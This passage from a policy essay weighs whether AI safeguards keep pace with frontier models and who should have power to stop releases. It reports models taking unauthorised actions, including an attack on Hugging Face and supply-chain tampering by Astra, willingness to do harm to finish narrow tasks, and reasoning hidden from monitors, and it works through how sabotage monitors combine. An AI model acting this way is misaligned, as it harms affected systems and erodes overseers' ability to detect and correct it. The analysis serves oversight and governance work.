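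Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how well a model can evade monitoring. The last is the most useful here because it directly compares the model with the safeguard. The research measure is changing quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the outside evaluators the company plans to bring in should check it.

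### Can interpretability tools take over from written reasoning?

Developers often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may become less effective because more of a model's thinking now happens internally, without appearing in words. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra.

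Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 the team said it was concentrating on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team judges that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

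Monitors that read a model's internal activity can be a useful second check. Suppose one monitor reads the written reasoning and catches 60% of sabotage attempts, while another reads internal activity and catches 50%. If they fail independently, both miss 20% of attempts (0.4 × 0.5). If a new model writes down less of its reasoning and the first monitor catches only 20%, both would miss 40%. To get back to 20%, the second monitor would have to catch 75% instead of 50%.

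For misalignment, keeping pace therefore means improving the internal tools fast enough to make up for what developers lose from written reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI could measure this by planting the same kinds of sabotage in each new generation of models and reporting how much each monitor catches alone and how much the monitors catch together.

### Different verdicts for misuse and misalignment

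The evidence suggests that safeguards against misuse of the best closed models have become considerably stronger, at least against the kinds of attack people have tried. The evidence is better for biology than for hacking. However, nobody has shown that the safeguard lag is shrinking, and automated attacks could reverse some of the gains. Open-weight models are in a worse position. AISI found in October that filtering dangerous data out of open biological models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training.

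The evidence on misalignment is more worrying. Monitoring now covers much more activity than it did in July, but the models are getting harder to monitor. Anthropic blamed the summer's break-ins partly on poor operational security, and its *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) also identifies two faults in its models' behavior: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in reports on earlier models but had not eliminated them.

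Tests of Astra also gave mixed results. The model had a perfect result in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident. But in September AISI reported that, in a new set of simulations, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) without permission more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour it was looking for without fixing the underlying tendency.

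A company could make a decent case that its controls on biological misuse are keeping pace with new models, but at the end of 2026 nobody has a comparable case for misalignment. So it would be wrong to say that controls in general are keeping pace.

### Results that should stop a release

A measurement does little good if no result would change the developer's plans. These results should stop a release until the developer has dealt with them:

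| Result | What should stop | What would allow it to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, and outsiders haven't tested the safeguards for it | General release | Outside testers finish, and breaking the safeguards costs more than a minimum set in advance |
| Someone finds a jailbreak that gives reliable access to such a capability | General release; if the model is already public, the affected types of request | The repair withstands automated variations on the attack |
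| The model takes serious unauthorised actions more often than its predecessor | All release, and internal use with access to real systems | The developer finds the cause, and the model does better on tests it was not trained to pass |
| Monitors miss more planted sabotage than a limit set in advance | All release, and sensitive internal work | The monitors meet the limit on new kinds of sabotage |

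Developers should choose the numbers in advance, as with a ceiling on risk, so they can't decide afterwards that a poor result was good enough.

Other results need investigation but shouldn't stop a release on their own. A rise in blocked attempts may only mean that monitoring has improved, and low perplexity doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

If safeguards fall further behind over several generations of models, the company should slow down training until the safeguards catch up. Delaying each release a little longer would satisfy the first condition, but the company would still be accumulating dangerous models faster than it could make them safe, and using them to build the next ones.

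## Who should have the power to approve or stop a release?

Even when a developer sets its stopping rules in advance, somebody has to decide whether a result breaks them, and it is usually the developer. Whether the right people made that decision is a separate question from whether they decided correctly. OpenAI may have been correct that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient, but it was judging its own product. The US government had a better claim to speak for the public when it forced Claude Fable 5 offline, but it acted on weak evidence.

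The political philosopher A. John Simmons makes a similar distinction in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), between showing that a state does more good than the alternatives and showing that it has a right to rule particular people. Doing more good doesn't give a state that right, just as being a better driver than your neighbour doesn't entitle you to take his car.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to experts. Roughly, he thinks an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. An AI company could claim authority on this basis because it knows its model best. But it profits from releasing the model, so its judgement is least reliable when the decision is close.

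Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied a more similar case, in which health insurers decide which treatments to pay for. Because reasonable people disagree about what is fair, Daniels and Sabin proposed a fair procedure. Insurers should publish their reasons, use reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and hear appeals, and someone should enforce these requirements. Unlike patients, who have a contract with their insurer, most people endangered by an AI release have no contract with the developer and can't each give consent, so they need a fair procedure even more.

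### Six tests of authority

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe what it takes for people to control an AI system. Someone has to be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop the system while that can still change the outcome. That person also has to answer for failing to act. Together with the philosophers' work, this suggests six tests for anyone who decides on a release:

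1. **Independence:** they don't earn more if the answer is yes.
2. **Evidence:** they can examine the model, its safeguards and the test results for themselves.
3. **Power:** they can stop the release, not just advise against it.
4. **Reasons:** they publish why they said yes or no.
5. **Appeal:** a company they refuse, or people the release would endanger, can ask someone else to look again.
6. **Liability:** somebody pays, or faces another penalty, if a careless decision causes harm.

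Independence depends on who manages and funds the checkers, as well as who employs them. When a software failure could kill astronauts, NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check the software. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about going without such independence. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Whoever has the power to stop a release must also be able to use it in practice. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each company to name the person who can stop a release and to show that somebody has used or tested that power under independent observation. If nobody has done either, the company should say so.

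Liability needs care because people who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. A surgeon, for example, can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge officials and executives by how they decided, including whether they answered warnings in writing, as well as by the results. This is a sensible idea, though three of them have an interest in it because they work on tools for reviewing decisions this way.

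### What the current rules require

Rules on AI releases can require a company to disclose information, test its model, or get permission. The first two are much more common.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Does it cover internal use? | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-approval | Whatever the company's own policy requires | Only if the policy does | No |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Disclosure to the regulator, and testing | Mostly not until the model is on the market, though the Code asks for risk assessment throughout development | Yes, but only by acting against a model already on the market |
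| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Yes, through risk assessments that companies summarise for the state | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosure | Largely as in California | No |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary testing | Its main concern is release | Not under the order itself |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary controls and audits | Partly, through internal monitoring | No |

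A company that approves its own releases can see more of the evidence than anyone else and can switch a model off fastest. But it isn't independent, and outsiders usually have nobody to appeal to.

The European Union comes closest to passing all six tests. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the voluntary Code also send the regulator a report on each new model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can challenge its decisions in court. But developers don't need approval before launching a model, so the Commission may act too late to prevent harm in the first few days.

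California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's law is similar, with a new state office to oversee it. These laws make it easier to catch a company that breaks its own promises, but the company still decides what to promise. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. The law's effect will also depend on how the state implements it, which is the subject of *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Ziosi (2026).

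Britain has one of the best testing bodies but little legal power behind it. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include the lack of a statutory power to get access to models, and gaps in controls on internal deployment and in the power to stop a release. Because Britain has no statutory power to get access, Anthropic was free to leave the country's AI Security Institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1.

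### Voluntary testing that works like a licence

The American executive order seems mild as written. The law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the order told three agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, set a threshold for which models are covered, and design a voluntary framework. A developer would give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners. A draft that the president rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

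One clause of the order rules out using it for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order also creates a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

Ten days after the president signed the order, the government restricted Fable 5, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that these events confirmed an earlier prediction that the order would in effect create involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank with quite different politics, also calls the system voluntary "in name only".

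A legal analysis on Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory without a statute authorizing it, and the order invokes none. The government instead used export controls against Anthropic, which made its later requests to other companies hard to refuse. Officials got much of the power of a licensing system without Congress deciding who should hold it or how a company could appeal.

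The system also does badly on published reasons. The administration finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it had not released the text. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who is allowed to see it. The government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for refusal. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike. There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests themselves secret, since criminals could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them.

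The White House Accord followed in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, though the White House was considering making it binding. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors can find problems that a company has missed or hidden, but they are less independent than they look if the company chooses and pays them. Their reports also don't stop a release unless somebody acts on them.

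### How far have embedded evaluators got?

Embedded evaluators should have good evidence for a release decision because they have employee-like access. Besides testing the model, they can see how the company trained it, what went wrong along the way, and whether staff objected. An outsider who gets the finished model for a week sees only what it does in tests.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models is an example of why this could matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An evaluator might have asked about the traffic sooner, but that is a guess, since the engineers also had access and missed its significance.

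By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI were still well short of what they had promised in September. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The outside review of OpenAI's monitoring, which took place over three weeks in the summer, was useful but much shorter than a permanent post.

Neither company has announced that an evaluator can stop a release. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop one. They compare the plans with bank supervision, which Amodei uses as his model, and think three things are missing: pay that the company can't cut off, a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to act once those steps are complete. Dave Karpf had similar doubts about who would pay the evaluators.

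They propose turning the evaluator into a supervisor, which would work like this:

1. All participating companies pay into a common fund, and an independent body uses it to employ the supervisors.
2. A supervisor with a concern takes it to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.
3. If the concern remains, the supervisor can stop a short, published list of actions. These are starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting agents work outside a sandbox.
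4. The company can appeal quickly. Only the independent body can extend an emergency stop, and it publishes any decision to override one, with a name and a reason.

All of this could begin without a new law, because a company could agree to it in a contract. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination.

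A company can leave a contract when a stop would hurt it most, and a company that signs alone risks falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop a release should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as some treaties do. They accept that binding companies that refuse to sign will require a law. In the meantime, a company could, with very little effort, publish the names of the people who can stop a release.

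### Proposals for a law

Amodei's proposals for legislation have five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three would help people find out how dangerous a model is. The last two would limit how fast companies develop AI, which addresses a danger that approving individual releases could miss.

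By December, Congress had three serious bills to consider. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee testing and would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues explain that the bills differ in who does the testing and when a company needs permission.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards.
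- The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

SAFE is the only one of the three that would let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. It also covers internal deployment, where several of 2026's worst incidents began. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency stops almost immediately, but SAFE's main weakness is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. If a new generation of models arrives every four months, about four would be released before then.

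FRONTIER looks like the lightest of the three, but a power to block models may be easier to abuse without binding standards. Under a written standard, a company can at least argue that it has complied.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, borrows more from national security. It proposes a common hazard scale for AI, similar to the scales for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with stronger safeguards required at each higher level. Federal agencies would publish the scale within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, much as Pentagon staff already work inside weapons factories.

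A common scale would be an improvement, because each company now decides for itself what counts as dangerous. But the paper leaves unclear whether an examiner who finds weak safeguards could stop a release or would have to persuade someone else to do it. Its liability proposals also apply only to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. They could penalize a company for hiding a serious risk from the Pentagon, but they wouldn't help a hospital that a criminal attacked using a public model.

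Other liability proposals go further. SAFE would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. A House draft from October would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand every model. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million for a company worth $100 billion, a tenth of the expected harm, and $1 million for a company worth $1 billion. Liability therefore works reasonably well for ordinary accidents, and worst for disasters caused by small companies.

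### The Glasswing Standard

The forum post *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* suggests a gentler approach, in which governments and the leading companies agree on a group of organisations that would get new models two or three months early, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos. Each organisation would regularly publish its opinion on whether the model was safe to release. At first they would only advise, with no authority or liability. Over time everyone could see whose warnings had been right, and governments could then build a formal approval process, perhaps one that required a large majority of the group to agree.

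The size of that majority matters. Suppose five organisations review each model independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model and a 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a dangerous one.

| Rule | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 41% | 99% |
| Two objections are needed | 8% | 91% |

Letting any one reviewer veto a release stops slightly more dangerous models but blocks far more safe ones. This rule would make sense for a model that could cause a catastrophe but would be excessive for most others. Real reviewers will miss some of the same dangers, so either rule would catch fewer dangerous models than the table suggests.

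A commenter on the post objected that early access would concentrate power, because most of the "trusted" partners would already be powerful organisations and a few months' lead is a considerable part of a model's life. The author replied that developers can monitor how partners use a model, and that membership could rotate. Monitoring should prevent the worst abuses, but the objection has some merit. A partner that benefits from having the model first might also find reasons to delay everyone else's access, a conflict of interest opposite to the developer's. Rotation would help reduce that conflict if enough qualified organisations exist.

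### Objections to government approval

The most serious objection is that officials could use the power arbitrarily or for political reasons. The government that restricted Fable 5 had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military use. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the chaotic ban might preview how federal oversight would work. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the ban. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, could block a release. Written criteria and quick court appeals would make it harder to punish a company for its politics, but judges may hesitate to question officials who cite secret intelligence.

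Review can also fall behind development. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, but reviewers need five months for each and check one at a time. After two years, the company will have built six models and the reviewers will have checked four, and the backlog will keep growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to publish the time between models and the time each review takes, though they caution that a review's length doesn't show its quality.

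Hiring more reviewers and letting them start during training would reduce delays. A deadline would stop officials from putting off a decision indefinitely. But if a model is released automatically when the deadline passes, a company gains by answering questions slowly, so the time reviewers spend waiting for information should not count toward the deadline.

Regulation tends to favour large firms, because they can spread its costs over more sales. A $20 million review would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company earning $20 billion, and 20% at one earning $100 million. Large companies may welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release, but only for models at the true frontier. This limit would exempt most small developers. But a small company that builds an equally dangerous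 model should also face testing, so the rule should depend on what a model can do and not only on the developer's size.

Separate rules in different places raise costs. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for one federal law that replaces state rules. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft from September would have done this and created a power to block unsafe models. The three newer bills leave stronger state laws in place. One national standard would be simpler, but a weak one that overrode state laws could leave the public less protected than before.

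### Objections to company discretion

The case against leaving the decision to companies applies even if they are honest. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding standards, and they wanted independent assessors to examine models before internal and external deployment.

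There is a strong argument against letting a company decide alone. It suffers only part of the harm from a bad release but most of the lost income from a delay. It can also change its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, and choose which outsiders to invite and when. Even if most of its decisions are right, its mistakes are likely to favor releasing too early.

Regulators have the opposite bias, toward delay. An official who approves a disastrous model will probably lose their job, but hardly anyone will blame an official whose delay keeps a useful medical tool off the market for three months. This is a reason to require regulators to explain refusals as well as approvals publicly, and to account for the harm caused by delay in both.

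Companies increasingly accept some outside involvement. OpenAI supports stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. But if a company can release a model even after a public body reports that it is dangerous, the company still has the final say.

### Which designs answer which objection?

| Objection | What would help | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may act arbitrarily or politically | Criteria set by law, published reasons, a fast appeal | Courts may defer to secret evidence |
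| Review may be slow | Examiners who start during training; deadlines | Some risks take longer to test than any deadline allows |
| Large firms may gain an advantage | Rules that apply only to dangerous capabilities; shared reviewers | A small firm with a dangerous model still has to meet them |
| Companies judge their own products | Supervisors paid from a common fund, with power to stop a release | Many qualified people have worked for the companies, or want to |
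| Harm can occur before release | Checks before internal deployment | Outsiders need access to closely guarded systems |
| Companies can abandon voluntary promises | A law, with penalties and liability | No company can pay for a catastrophe |

Most models don't need government approval. For those that could cause a catastrophe, both the developer and an independent regulator should have to agree to a release, and either should be able to stop one. The regulator would need its own funding, standards written into law, a deadline for its decisions, and a court that can overrule it quickly. It should also be able to stop the developer's internal use of a model when the danger comes from the model itself.

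Such a regulator will still make mistakes. It may take more than 18 months to set up, and companies will release several more generations of models before then. Companies could already give their embedded evaluators a limited power to stop a release, and those that say they would welcome regulation have little excuse for refusing. The contract granting this power would require several months' notice to end.
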